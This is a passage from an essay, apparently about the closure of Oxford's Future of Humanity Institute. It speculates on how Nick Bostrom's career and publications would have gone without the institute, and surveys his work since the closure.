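When staff discussed ways to save the institute, they were reluctant to leave Oxford. In a 2018 poem about FHI, Bostrom wrote that its members' unusual habits were "shielded from ridicule" among people who still wore academic gowns. He now wishes he had closed the institute in 2019 or 2020.

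### Bostrom's career without the institute

If Martin had never paid for FHI, Bostrom would still have been a strong candidate for an academic job in 2005. He had published in leading philosophy journals, and that year he and the physicist Max Tegmark had a paper in *Nature* on the risk of a cosmic disaster destroying the Earth. He might have found a lectureship in an ordinary department. His most likely way to stay at Oxford was through Savulescu's Uehiro Centre, which had opened in 2003 and was a partner in the EU project on enhancement.

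At either place he would probably have written more about enhancement and less about catastrophe, because academics rewarded work on enhancement. In the AcademicInfluence.com list, his article with Sandberg on cognitive enhancement has 515 citations and his history of transhumanism has 447, more than any of the concept papers. FHI also pushed him toward enhancement in its early years, but by about 2010 it had enough freedom to change its focus.

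Teaching would have slowed him down too. Suppose, for illustration, that an ordinary job had halved the time he could spend on risk, and that he had written the same things in the same order. His work after 2005 would then have taken twice as long. The draft on information hazards would have appeared in 2013 instead of 2009, and the unilateralist's curse would have been named in 2019 instead of 2012. *Superintelligence* would have come out in 2023, after ChatGPT had made the public worry about AI, and the vulnerable world paper would not appear until 2031. These dates are too late if he had won further fellowships or given up less important work first. A third possibility is that Thiel, Tallinn or someone like them would have paid him to work outside a university, as Thiel was already doing for MIRI.

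Since the closure Bostrom has worked in roughly that way. He founded a non-profit, the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, and is its principal researcher. His book *Deep Utopia* (2024) is about what people would live for if technology had solved their practical problems. *The Economist* discussed it even though its publisher, Ideapress, was small. But the book came out a few weeks before FHI closed, so he wrote it while he still had his Oxford post. By August 2026 his website also listed *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, a paper suggesting that powerful beings elsewhere in the universe may have preferences or agreements that should affect how people build AI. A paper with Shulman on the moral status of digital minds was still awaiting publication, but its latest version dates from 2023, before the closure.

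So he evidently doesn't need the university to write strange papers or get them noticed. That was much less certain in 2005, when he had no bestseller and few rich admirers. None of his work since 2024 has produced a term as widely used as "information hazard", but it is too early to judge his recent work by that, because hardly anyone outside his circle was using that term two years after he posted the draft on information hazards.
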